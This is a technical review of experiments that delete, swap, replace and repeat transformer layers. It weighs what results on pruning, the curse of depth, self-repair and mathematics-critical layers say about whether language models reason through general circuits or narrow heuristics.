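# What removing and rearranging transformer layers shows about whether language models reason with a general circuit or a collection of heuristics

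## The two hypotheses and the experiments that bear on them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what comes before it. Nearly all such models are transformers, and most of a transformer is a stack of layers that share one design and differ only in their learned weights. After training, researchers can delete a layer, swap two, replace one with a copy of another or run some of them twice, and then measure what the model can still do.

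Researchers use the results as evidence in a dispute about how these models reason. One side holds that a model contains a general reasoning circuit, a set of components that carries out the same procedure whether the question concerns algebra, law or computer code. The other side holds that a model is a bag of heuristics, many narrow learned rules that are each valid for some inputs and whose combined outputs produce the answer. A general procedure should work even on problems unlike anything in the training text, whereas narrow rules should fail wherever none of them fits.

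Editing layers requires access to a model's weights, so almost all the evidence comes from open-weight models. Most of it also concerns the computation a model does for a single token.

### How a transformer computes

A model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one in a table. The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, in which each token can draw on itself and earlier tokens but not on later ones. Each layer in turn adds something to every vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream, which at any depth is the original vector plus everything the layers so far have added. The paper treats it as a channel through which all layers communicate and which does no processing of its own.

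Each layer has two steps. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. It has several heads that work in parallel. Each head gives every available token a weight and adds a weighted mix of their information to the current token's vector. In the prompt "Paris is the capital of", a head can carry information about Paris to the last token, where the model has to produce "France". The second step, the feed-forward step, processes each token separately. It contains thousands of neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the token's vector and adds a vector of its own in proportion to its response.

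Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the layer in four lines, which in slightly simplified notation are:

- a = Attention(Norm(x))
- x′ = x + a
- m = FeedForward(Norm(x′))
- x_next = x′ + m

Here x is the residual stream as it enters the layer, and Norm rescales it to a standard size before each step reads it. If f(x) stands for the sum of the two additions, a + m, the whole layer reduces to

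x_next = x + f(x)

and f(x) is the layer update. Some models, such as the Pythia family, run the two steps side by side instead of one after the other, but they too add the results to x.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The model writes a sentence by picking a token, appending it to the text and running another forward pass for the next one.

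### Why researchers can edit the stack

Transformer layers can be rearranged partly because any layer can take the output of any other as its input. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) point out that the layers of a trained transformer differ only in position and parameter values. Their main test model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, has 32 layers of 202 million parameters each. They compare the middle layers to painters on an assembly line, each of whom adds a few strokes to the canvas or passes it along untouched. Experiments are needed to test whether a layer still does something useful when it is moved earlier or later in the sequence.

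The other part is the addition. In an older kind of network each layer replaces its input, so two layers compute f₂(f₁(x₀)), and without the first one the second receives something it has never seen. Two layers that add give

x₂ = x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₀ + f₁(x₀))

Deleting the first of the two layers leaves x₀ + f₂(x₀). This removes the update f₁ from the sum and may also change the second layer's update, because its input has changed. Swapping the layers instead gives x₀ + f₂(x₀) + f₁(x₀ + f₂(x₀)), which keeps both updates but computes each from a different input. The two orders give quite different sums if either layer depends much on the other's update, and nearly the same sum otherwise.

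Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted and shuffled layers in image classifiers a year before the first transformer. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures. One had 15 layers, each replacing its input, and the other had 54 blocks, each adding to its input. Deleting any single layer of the first network reduced its accuracy to chance. In the second, deleting a single block usually made no noticeable difference, though deleting one that reduces the image's resolution had a modest effect. The error rose smoothly as they deleted or shuffled more blocks.

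Veit and colleagues explained this by multiplying out the sum. A signal can either enter or bypass each block, so a network of n blocks contains 2ⁿ paths from input to output. Deleting one block removes half of the paths. Deleting ten of the 54 still leaves 2⁴⁴ paths, and the error stayed around 0.2. They concluded that such a network behaves like an ensemble of many shallower networks whose outputs are added together.

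Nobody thinks these image classifiers reason, yet they tolerated the same changes to their layers. Some of a language model's robustness must therefore come from the additive design, regardless of what the layers have learned to do. This means that a model still working after such changes is weak evidence for either hypothesis. Which layers matter, for which tasks, and in what order is more informative.

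### Four operations on a six-layer stack

Take a model with six layers, numbered from the input upwards. The weights stay frozen throughout.

| Operation | Layers run, in order | Effect on the stack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 2 3 4 5 6 | |
| Deletion of layer 3 | 1 2 4 5 6 | One function lost, one step fewer |
| Interchange of layers 3 and 4 | 1 2 4 3 5 6 | No function lost, order changed |
| Replacement of layer 4 with a copy of layer 3 | 1 2 3 3 5 6 | One function lost, same number of steps |
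| Repetition of the block 3–4 | 1 2 3 4 3 4 5 6 | No function lost, two steps more |

Reordering is the broader term for any change of sequence that keeps every layer, so it takes in interchange, full reversal and random shuffling.

Papers use different names for these operations. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, delete single layers and call this zero ablation, because deleting a layer is equivalent to setting its update to zero. They interchange only neighbouring layers. Sun and colleagues overwrite a stretch of middle layers with the weights of the centre layer and call this "Middle Repeat", but in the table's terms it is replacement. It would turn the toy stack into something like 1 3 3 3 3 6, and the functions of layers 2, 4 and 5 would be lost. True repetition keeps every layer's function, and confusing the two would make the evidence on repeated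 layers look contradictory.

### What the two hypotheses assert

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) defines a circuit as a minimal subset of connected components (attention heads and feed-forward steps) that does the computation for one specific task. To test a candidate circuit, the researchers replace the activity of every component outside it with that component's average and measure how much of the model's performance remains. Their circuit for two-number arithmetic in Llama 3 8B preserved 96 percent of the performance. A circuit in this sense can contain a clean algorithm or many special cases, so finding one does not yet favour a general reasoning circuit over a collection of heuristics.

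The general hypothesis claims more. *CircuitProbe* (2026) describes reasoning circuits as contiguous blocks of layers that perform "coherent cognitive operations", but leaves open how to recognise such an operation from the outside. To be testable, the hypothesis must make three more specific claims. The same components must matter for reasoning in unrelated subjects. Within them, later steps must use the results of earlier ones. Damage to them must hurt problems that need reasoning more than it hurts recalling a fact or choosing a grammatical ending. Finding that one group of layers handles algebra and a different group handles legal questions would count against the hypothesis. So would finding that the shared layers do something every task needs, such as assembling word pieces into words, since damaging them would then hurt other tasks as well as reasoning.

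Nikankin and colleagues use "bag of heuristics" for an unordered combination of simple rules, which they report finding in individual neurons that handle arithmetic. They contrast it with a robust algorithm, such as the column addition that children learn, which works for every input of its kind, and with memorisation, which stores each question with its answer. A heuristic lies between the two. It covers a range of inputs but gives only partial information about the answer, so the model answers correctly when enough heuristics point to the right answer. If this hypothesis is correct, different inputs, even within one subject, should depend on different rules, and removing a rule should hurt performance only on the inputs that fit it. The rules' contributions should also add up to roughly the same result in any order.

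The heuristics hypothesis also has looser versions. The 2026 essay *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* describes a model as a lookup-table-like collection of shallow circuits, each able to use another's output. The essay is mainly about circuits that follow one another from token to token. If heuristics can also feed one another within a single forward pass, their order matters, and a long enough chain of them is hard to distinguish from a procedure. Critics object that a collection with no limit on its size or on how its heuristics combine could fit any result.

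### Two views in between

Some researchers describe the stack as a staged pipeline, a view that fits neither hypothesis neatly. In this view, early layers read the input, middle layers process it, and late layers write the output. Lad and colleagues propose four stages. The first layers join word pieces into words and names, and the next build features that describe the context. From about the halfway point, layers turn those features into candidates for the next token, and the last layers sharpen the choice by suppressing features that are no longer needed. Lad and colleagues call the boundaries between stages fuzzy and their evidence tentative.

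*LLM Neuroanatomy II*, a 2026 blog post, proposes that language models work in three phases: encoding, reasoning and decoding. To support this, its author ran four sentences through Qwen3.5-27B, a 64-layer model: a factual and a poetic one in English, and both again in Chinese. He then compared the internal vectors layer by layer, using a similarity score on which 1 means that two vectors point the same way. Averaged over all layers, a sentence and its translation scored 0.920, and two different sentences in the same language scored 0.882. After he subtracted the component common to all four sentences, similarity depended mainly on language in roughly the first five layers and on content from about layer 10 to layer 50. Past layer 55 the vectors became specific to the language again. Layers that represent content regardless of language are a plausible place for reasoning to happen, but the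 sample is small and the experiment doesn't show that reasoning happens there.

The remaining view, gradual refinement, is that every layer improves a running guess. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2017) made this idea precise for image networks by describing each block as an approximate step of gradient descent, a small move in the direction that reduces the error. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to language models in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. For every layer, they trained a simple translator that converts that layer's vector into probabilities for the next token. These guesses tended to converge smoothly on the model's final output.

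*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used the same instrument and found that the top guess after the first layer of Pythia-6.9B was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75 percent of the time. Only about a third of the model's final predictions were among those ten tokens, and later layers changed almost 80 percent of the early guesses. These early guesses may partly reflect the instrument, because a translator trained to match the final output would predict common words wherever a layer gave it little information about that output.

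Refinement may also describe only part of a model. Csordás and colleagues skipped layers of Llama 3.1 70B one at a time and measured how much the updates of all later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed them a good deal, while skipping one in the second half changed them little, although those layers mattered just as much for the output. The earlier layers seem to integrate information, and the later ones seem to make more or less independent adjustments.

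The four views overlap because they address different questions. The two main hypotheses differ on how general the model's procedures are, the pipeline view describes where in the stack each kind of work happens, and the refinement view describes how the updates accumulate. A pipeline's middle stage could contain a general circuit, as *LLM Neuroanatomy II* suggests, or a bag of heuristics. In its simplest form, though, each view leads to different expectations about the layer experiments.

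| View | Deletion | Reordering | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning circuit | Losing a layer of the circuit harms reasoning in all subjects at once | Severe harm inside the circuit, because its steps depend on one another | Repeating the complete circuit helps across tasks; repeating a fragment does not |
| Bag of heuristics | Small losses, on different questions for different layers | Little harm, because votes add up in any order | No general gain; some votes count twice |
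| Staged pipeline | Severe where a stage has few layers, mild inside a long stage | Mild within a stage, severe across a boundary | Harmless or helpful within a stage, harmful across a boundary |
| Gradual refinement | Small losses that grow smoothly with the number of layers removed | Little harm between neighbours, more over longer distances | A small gain that shrinks with each further pass |

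These predictions are naive because they ignore the side effects of an edit. Every layer after the edit receives vectors unlike those it received in training, and may fail for that reason alone. Several cells of the table are also nearly the same. For example, under three of the four views, a model should lose little when a single middle layer is removed. After presenting the evidence, this report assesses how well the predictions hold and whether they can separate the views at all.

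### The benchmarks and what a score measures

Five tests recur in these experiments.

- GSM8K: school-level mathematical word problems that end in a number.
- MMLU: exam questions from dozens of subjects, with four answers labelled A to D.
- HellaSwag: short everyday scenes with four possible continuations, one of them sensible.
- LAMBADA: passages whose last word the model has to predict.
- HumanEval+: short programming tasks, graded by running the model's code against a set of tests.

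Some experiments measure KL divergence instead of benchmark scores. KL divergence measures how much the altered model's next-token probabilities differ from the original's, so it captures any change in behaviour, including changes that wouldn't make a correct answer wrong.

For MMLU and HellaSwag, the experimenter usually supplies the options and counts the one to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Random guessing scores 25 percent. On GSM8K and HumanEval+, the model has to generate its answer, which can take hundreds of tokens, and guessing scores close to zero. Each token comes from a separate forward pass and becomes part of the input to the next, so an edit to the layers affects every pass, and one wrong digit early on can make everything after it wrong. The same edit can therefore appear to do little damage on MMLU and severe damage on GSM8K even if it has no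 particular effect on reasoning.

Generating an answer also lets a model do more computation. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains that one forward pass has a fixed depth however long the input is, and that a model that writes intermediate tokens can solve problems that no single pass can. In the paper's experiments on open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, erasing the written reasoning lowered accuracy on two sets of hard mathematics problems, AIME and MATH-500, by 0.52 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. A test that requires a generated answer therefore measures work spread over many passes, while one that asks for a single letter measures only what the model can do in one pass.

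Even that one pass includes work unrelated to the question's subject. Gupta and colleagues found that in Pythia-6.9B, the four letters of an MMLU question rise to the top of the ranking within the first half of the layers, and the model chooses among them later. They confirmed the split by taking the vector at the answer position from a different task, in which the model labels a text "positive" or "negative", and copying it into a run on an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the vector into an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it into a late one. Gupta and colleagues call the second phase reasoning, though the experiment shows only when the model settles on an option, not how. It also shows that an edited model can lose the answer format separately from the answer. Option scoring hides that kind of failure because it compares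 only the four letters, but the failure counts as a wrong answer on a test where the model has to write its answer.

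## Deleting layers and why models often survive it

Skipping one middle layer changes surprisingly few of a language model's predictions, and some models keep their multiple-choice scores after losing a third of their layers. This robustness is partly explained by the fact that each layer adds to the output of the layers before it instead of replacing it. Other mechanisms that have little to do with how a model reasons probably explain much of the rest.

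### Deleting one layer

Lad and colleagues skipped each layer in turn, and separately swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, without retraining. They reported that the altered models kept 72 to 95 percent of their top-prediction accuracy on ordinary text, measured by how often their most probable next token matched the intact model's. That range must exclude the first layer, because altering it severely damaged every model they tried. The damaged models spread their probability over a great many tokens rather than getting stuck on one word.

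Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer extends the lookup table by converting raw token vectors into the form the other layers use. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, but GPT-2's predictions mostly stayed the same.

Models tolerate losing middle layers better than losing the first or last ones. This pattern led them to the four stages outlined earlier, which they name detokenization, feature engineering, prediction ensembling and residual sharpening. Deletion barely distinguishes the two middle stages, so they used other measurements to separate them. Around the middle layers, a simple classifier that reads the internal vectors is best at telling whether "bank" means the side of a river or a place that holds money. Neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens become common from about the halfway point and peak at roughly 85 percent of the depth,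 after which neurons that lower probabilities outnumber them.

In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) removed the last layer of Llama 2 7B and measured perplexity, or how badly the model predicts text. Perplexity rose from 7.60 to 13.37. It rose to only 7.65 when they removed just the layer's attention, but to 12.35 when they removed just its feed-forward step. They suspect that this step belongs with the conversion of vectors into token scores, much as the first layer seems to belong with the lookup table.

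### Deleting many layers

Two studies that first appeared in March 2024 showed how far the cuts could go, mostly on Meta's Llama 2 models from 2023. Men and colleagues ranked layers by a score they call Block Influence:

BI = 1 − average of cos(x, x_next)

Here x and x_next are the residual stream before and after the layer, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average is over all tokens in a sample text. A layer that barely changes the vector's direction scores close to 0. They computed the scores once, then deleted the lowest-scoring layers together without retraining the model.

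Llama 2 13B did almost as well on MMLU after ten of its 40 layers were removed. The intact model scored 55.0, and the cut model scored 54.7 according to the paper's results table or 52.2 according to its introduction. Across 13 benchmarks, the cut model kept 92 percent of the intact model's average score, and Llama 2 7B kept 86 percent after a similar cut. These averages somewhat overstate how much ability the cut models kept. The intact models already scored at about the level of guessing on two of the 13 tests, so removing layers could hardly lower those scores.

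When the models had to write a summary instead, the 7B model's score fell from 19.4 to 0.7, although the 13B model kept most of its score. A model can also become much worse at predicting text, as measured by perplexity, while answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions as accurately as before. In a compressed version of Llama 2 7B, removing nine of the 32 layers raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8 but left the MMLU score unchanged at about 43.

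Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed one contiguous block instead of scattered layers. To cut n layers, they compared the residual stream entering each possible block of n layers with the stream leaving it, using the angular distance

d = (1/π) × arccos(cos(x_in, x_out))

at the last token of each text. Two vectors at right angles are 0.5 apart on this scale. They deleted the block with the smallest distance, and then gave the model a short course of recovery training on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

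MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came when 45 to 55 percent of the layers were gone in the Llama 2 family, which includes the 80-layer Llama-2-70B. It came at about 35 percent for Mistral 7B, 25 percent for Phi-2 and only 20 percent for the Qwen models. Recovery training improved the scores modestly and slightly increased the share of layers that could be removed before the drop.

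After recovery training, the loss on ordinary next-token prediction rose slowly and steadily as more layers were removed, even at the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. This suggests that the collapse doesn't mark the loss of an indispensable circuit, and that at least part of it comes from how MMLU turns a model's probabilities into right and wrong answers. Some abilities also declined before the collapse. Performance on mathematical word problems fell after even small cuts, while MMLU accuracy was still flat.

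Gromov and colleagues also tried a cruder method, removing the deepest layers except the last without measuring anything. The results were poor without recovery training, but with it this method nearly matched the one that used measurements to choose which layers to remove. They take this as strong evidence that the training repairs the mismatch between the layers on either side of the gap rather than teaching the model new knowledge. That seems plausible given how little training was involved, but it means the most impressive figures describe a repaired model rather than the original with layers removed.

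Men and colleagues concluded that the layers are highly redundant. Gromov and colleagues left open whether training fails to make proper use of the deeper layers or the shallow layers hold most of the knowledge. Since 2025, researchers have pursued the first explanation and traced much of the effect to a design choice unrelated to reasoning.

### What a deletion takes out of the sum

The path expansion of Veit and colleagues gives an exact account of what disappears with a layer. The output of two layers splits into four terms:

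x₂ = x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₀) + [f₂(x₀ + f₁(x₀)) − f₂(x₀)]

The term x₀ is the path that bypasses both layers. Each of the next two terms is a path through one layer only, and equals what that layer would add if it received just the original vector. The bracket is the path through both layers, and equals the change that the first layer's update causes in the second layer's update.

Deleting either layer removes that layer's own term and the bracket. Three layers give eight paths, and deleting layer 2 leaves four: one through no layers, one through layer 1 only, one through layer 3 only, and one through both.

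The number of paths lost can't explain why models survive losing a middle layer but not the first, because deleting any layer removes exactly half of the paths. The effect depends on how much each path contributes. Veit and colleagues found that these contributions differed widely during training. In their network of 54 blocks, more than 95 percent of the paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks, but paths longer than about 20 blocks contributed almost nothing to the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights. Training mainly shaped the shorter paths, which may be why no block came to depend heavily on any other.

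Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates and a layer adds an update of length 5 at right angles to it. The next layer rescales its input to length 1, so the effect of deleting the earlier layer depends on how far the deletion shifts that rescaled input.

| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Stream before the layer | (5, 0) | (100, 0) |
| Layer update | (0, 5) | (0, 5) |
| Stream after the layer | (5, 5) | (100, 5) |
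| Cosine similarity, before and after | 0.707 | 0.999 |
| Block Influence | 0.293 | 0.001 |
| Shift in the next layer's input if the layer is missing | 77% of its length | 5% of its length |

If an early layer and a late layer add the same amount to the running total, deleting the late one does almost no harm. The total is much larger by then, so the layers after it still receive nearly the same input as they did in training.

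Block Influence measures how far a layer turns a vector, but even a very small turn can change the model's answer. Suppose that two candidate words have equal scores except for what the second coordinate contributes. Then the late layer, with a Block Influence of only 0.001, determines which word scores higher. The measure is still useful on average, since Men and colleagues found that deleting layers with higher Block Influence tends to hurt perplexity more.

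### The curse of depth

Deep layers do resemble the late layer in this example, mainly because most current models rescale the residual stream before each step uses it, an arrangement called pre-norm. The size of an update then depends little on the size of the stream, while the stream keeps growing because nothing shrinks it. Men and colleagues calculated that in a model with random weights, the stream's length after L layers has grown roughly in proportion to √L while each update stays about the same size. The size of an update relative to the stream therefore falls as 1/√L, so going from layer 4 to layer 64 would cut it to a quarter. They found the same tendency in trained models, where the calculation no longer strictly applies.

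Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, looked at how a layer's output responds to small changes in its input. For a pre-norm step this response is

I + J

where I is the identity, meaning that the change passes straight through, and J is whatever the step's own computation adds. J shrinks as the stream grows. If it shrinks far enough, the layer does little more than hand on what it receives. Their formal result assumes that vectors and weights follow independent normal distributions, which is not true of a trained network, so their measurements carry more weight than the theorem. In a trained Llama 2 7B, the response of the deep layers did come close to the identity.

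They also deleted single layers from newer models, including Qwen3, and tested them on MMLU without retraining. Consistent with the broad finding of 2024, removing any one of a wide range of layers, particularly those beyond the 18th, caused minimal loss in performance. In BERT-Large, an older model, the deep layers were important and the early layers were expendable. BERT uses post-norm, which rescales the stream after the addition and so keeps it from growing.

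BERT differs from the other models in many ways, so Sun, Song and colleagues trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they placed the normalisation, and the reversal appeared again. The post-norm model lost little performance when they removed early layers and much more when they removed deep ones, while the pre-norm model lost little when they removed most layers after the first.

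An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Accelerating Training of Transformer-Based Language Models with Progressive Layer Dropping*, Zhang and He (2020) trained post-norm and pre-norm versions of BERT while randomly skipping half of the layers. This seriously damaged the post-norm version but only slightly slowed the pre-norm version's learning.

If moving one rescaling step can reverse the ranking of layers by importance, then a map of deletable layers reflects the training recipe at least as much as any procedure the model has learned. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to locate reasoning by deleting layers. A defender of the general circuit could reply that the two models may have learned their procedures at different depths. These experiments neither rule that out nor support it.

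The name "curse of depth" also overstates how idle the deep layers are. Sun, Song and colleagues write that these layers contribute less "but not nothing", and Gromov and colleagues found that cutting them raised the loss on ordinary text even where MMLU scores held steady. These layers may change their input only slightly and still adjust the model's final next-token scores. Some of their attention heads do look idle. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) examines heads that put most of their weight on the marker at the start of the text, which contains no information about what follows. Such heads cluster in the deeper layers, and removing any one of them left performance close to normal.

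The curse of depth looks like a result of how models are currently designed and trained, and better methods may remove it. Sun, Song and colleagues proposed LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the rescaled input of layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ to slow the growth of the residual stream. It lowered the training loss in models from 130 million to 7 billion parameters, but it is less clear whether it did so by making deep layers more useful. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that the method did not improve the use of later layers, and in some tests it seemed to make models rely more on earlier ones. It also found that models that started shallow and gained layers during training used their later layers more. *LayerRoPE* (2026) found that LayerNorm Scaling gets worse beyond 96 layers and ordinary pre-norm stops improving after 256, while the paper's own method keeps improving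 almost steadily up to 512.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) estimated how many layers do meaningful work in Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models used more layers, but the proportion stayed about the same. It was no higher in versions trained to write out long chains of reasoning, and the models did not use more layers on harder problems. Hu and colleagues suggest that models trained this way reason better because they write more, not because they do deeper computation for each token. If so, deleting layers from a single forward pass may not reveal why their reasoning improved.

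### Self-repair

Small updates explain only part of this. Removing a component that contributes a lot to the answer sometimes weakens the answer by less than the component contributed, because other parts of the model make up some of the difference. Researchers call this self-repair.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied self-repair in single attention heads. They first measured a head's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the final score of the correct next token. Then they replaced that output with the head's output on an unrelated text and measured how far the score fell. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is the difference, 0.3.

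Self-repair appeared across model families and sizes, mainly when heads in later layers were removed. It was incomplete and erratic. A model could compensate almost fully for losing a head on one token and hardly at all for losing the same head on the next, and occasionally removing a head raised the correct token's score.

Part of the effect involves no reaction by later layers at all. Before a model computes its token scores, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by less and everything that remains counts for more. If S is the divisor before the removal and S′ the divisor after it, Rushing and Nanda show that

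change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original score is 15, the lost direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. With these invented but reasonable numbers, a two percent change in the divisor explains the whole gap in the example above. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30 percent of self-repair in real models to this effect.

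For one head in the smaller Pythia-160M, setting the output to zero reduced the normalization divisor on every one of the tokens where the head contributed most. Substituting the head's output from another text reduced it on about 91 percent of them. Deleting a layer also sets an output to zero, so it is likely to reduce the divisor and boost the remaining outputs in the same way.

The other mechanism they identify involves feed-forward neurons that normally cancel part of what earlier components have written. When a component's output is missing, these neurons have less to cancel, so the correct token loses less of its score. Only a few neurons do this on any given text, and they differ between texts.

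It is unclear why models would have learned to repair themselves, since nothing deletes their heads during ordinary training. Rushing and Nanda tentatively favour gradual refinement as an explanation. If each layer improves the current guess, whatever that guess is, the layers after a deletion will undo some of the damage without having learned to repair anything. A bag of heuristics would also lose less from a deletion if several heuristics supported the same answer. Self-repair makes deletion less informative in general, because removing a component that does important work can have little effect.

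### How sensitivity to deletion develops during training

Nearly all of these experiments examined finished models. In *Persistent Depth Ordering Amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026) followed five models through pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from raw text. The models came from the OLMo-2, SmolLM2 and Pythia families and had 1 to 13 billion parameters. At five checkpoints between roughly 10 and 100 percent of training, they skipped one layer at a time, leaving the first and last in place, and counted how often the top prediction changed. They gave the intact and altered models the same fixed text so that early mistakes could not accumulate. They also tested three of the models on mathematical text and computer code, for a total of 11 combinations of model and text.

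The ranking of layers from least to most sensitive was fairly stable. Between neighbouring checkpoints, the median rank correlation was 0.906, where 1 means an identical order. It fell to 0.831, 0.730 and 0.675 as the gap between checkpoints grew. Between the first and last checkpoints, the correlation ranged from 0.380 to 0.785, depending on the combination.

The amount of damage changed much more than the rankings did, and the 20 percent of layers that changed most accounted for a median of 65.5 percent of the total change. Although the rankings were stable overall, some of the shifts within them matter in practice. Tao and colleagues also analysed six separate training runs of a smaller model, Pythia-160M. The two layers that mattered least were the sixth and eighth of twelve at an early checkpoint, but the ninth and tenth by the end of training.

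Within a model, the layers whose sensitivity changed were nearly the same for general text, mathematics and code, with a median correlation of 0.954. A general reasoning circuit would produce that pattern, but so would layers that do basic work for every kind of text. Two details favour the second explanation. The change was largest in the front third of the stack in nine of the 11 combinations, and the test measured next-token prediction in mathematical text, not whether the model could solve the problem.

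Deleting a layer may do more damage late in training either because the layer now contributes more or because the layers after it now react more strongly to a disturbance. Tao and colleagues used Pythia-160M and OLMo-2 7B to separate these two explanations.

1. They measured the size of the missing update relative to the residual stream, for each token and layer, at an early and a late checkpoint.
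2. They took the smaller of the two sizes as a common limit and set targets at a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of it.
3. At each checkpoint they removed only as much of the layer's update as the target allowed, and let the remaining layers run normally.
4. They compared the resulting next-token probabilities with the intact model's, using a symmetric relative of KL divergence.

Because the disturbance now has the same relative size at both checkpoints, any remaining difference comes from its direction and from how the rest of the network responds to it.

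In Pythia-160M, ordinary deletion changed 29.0 percent of top predictions at the early checkpoint and 36.9 percent at the end. Over the same period, the relative size of the missing update grew from 0.39 to 0.59. When disturbances were matched in size, the average response across the four targets fell slightly, from 0.0290 to 0.0264. So the layers became harder to remove because they contributed more, even though the rest of the network became slightly less sensitive on average. However, the response to the smallest disturbances rose during training, while the response to the two largest fell.

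OLMo-2 7B developed differently. Its missing updates stayed at 0.39 throughout training, and both the ordinary and the matched response declined. With only one training run, it is hard to tell whether scale, the training data or chance caused the difference.

A falling response could mean that later layers had learned to repair the specific damage a deletion causes. To test this, Tao and colleagues disturbed the stream by the same amount in random directions and in directions taken from the missing updates of other tokens. At the end of Pythia's training, the later layers damped the real missing update more than a random disturbance but less than one taken from another token. This did not meet the standard for targeted compensation that they had set in advance. The result therefore does not support the idea that later layers detect a missing layer and compensate for it. It also does not contradict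 Rushing and Nanda, who removed single heads rather than whole layers and counted the change in the final divisor as repair.

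## Which abilities fail when layers are removed

Most experiments in which models still performed well after losing layers measured next-token prediction or multiple-choice scores. Performance drops much more when models have to write out a solution. Deleting one particular layer can leave a model unable to solve most of the school-level word problems it solved before, even though it still writes fluent English and answers trivia questions.

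### Single layers that mathematics depends on

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, deleted layers one at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They tested four versions of each model: the pretrained base model, one tuned to follow instructions, one trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning (distillation), and one trained by reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. They used 1,000 problems from GSM8K and the 500 harder problems in MATH-500.

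In Qwen, which has 28 layers, deleting layer 23 (counting from 0) did the most damage, and its neighbours mattered somewhat. In Llama, which has 32, the critical layers were 15 and 18. Deleting one of these layers typically cut accuracy by 60 to 80 percent. The pattern was much the same in all four versions and at every level of difficulty, so Nepal and colleagues conclude that pretraining determines which layers matter for mathematics and that later training doesn't change them.

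They then ran the same deletions on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, and found no critical layers. The largest drops were between 10 and 30 percent. The comparison with mathematics isn't quite fair, because a word problem needs a series of correct steps, while a trivia answer takes only a few words and the scoring program accepted any response that contained the right name. This weakens the apparent evidence that mathematics needs something that recall does not.

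Members of the same group extended the method to programming and summarization. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) deleted single layers from instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They tested the models on GSM8K, the programming tasks of HumanEval+ and the news summarization tasks of XSUM. Some layers were expendable, including several early ones in Qwen and some deep ones in Llama. Deleting others caused sharp drops in mathematics or programming, and the depth of these layers differed between models and tasks. Summaries hardly suffered unless the deletion made the model's text completely incoherent.

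Summaries are also generated, so having to generate text can't fully explain the failures. But a summary can still be useful despite a badly chosen word, while a wrong digit or a missing bracket usually ruins a calculation or a program.

### Removing a quarter of the layers and retraining

Recovery training might repair this kind of damage, as it did for Gromov and colleagues on MMLU. Shrestha and colleagues tried it in three steps:

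1. They removed a quarter of the layers, seven from Qwen and eight from Llama or Mistral, usually those with the lowest Block Influence.
2. They had the intact model answer tens of thousands of prompts.
3. They trained the cut model on those answers with QLoRA, a cheap method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones.

Training on the intact model's own answers generally worked better than training on the answers that came with the prompts. After this training, Llama kept about 90 percent of its original score, averaged over seven multiple-choice tests, but only 63.4 percent over four tests with written answers. On the written tests, it kept about 76 percent on GSM8K and 75 percent on XSUM, but 39 percent on MBPP+, where the model writes short programs from a description. Qwen kept 80.5 percent on the multiple-choice tests and 46.8 percent on the written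 ones.

They also retrained all the weights on GSM8K's own practice problems, which gave the models an easier way to recover. Removing layers had lowered Llama's accuracy on GSM8K from 79.3 percent to 0.9 percent, and retraining raised it to 51.5 percent at best. Qwen fell from 89.4 percent to 2.1 percent and recovered to 65.2 percent. Mistral, which scored 46.1 percent before layers were removed, reached only 11.3 percent after retraining, but more than half of the solutions it learned from were wrong.

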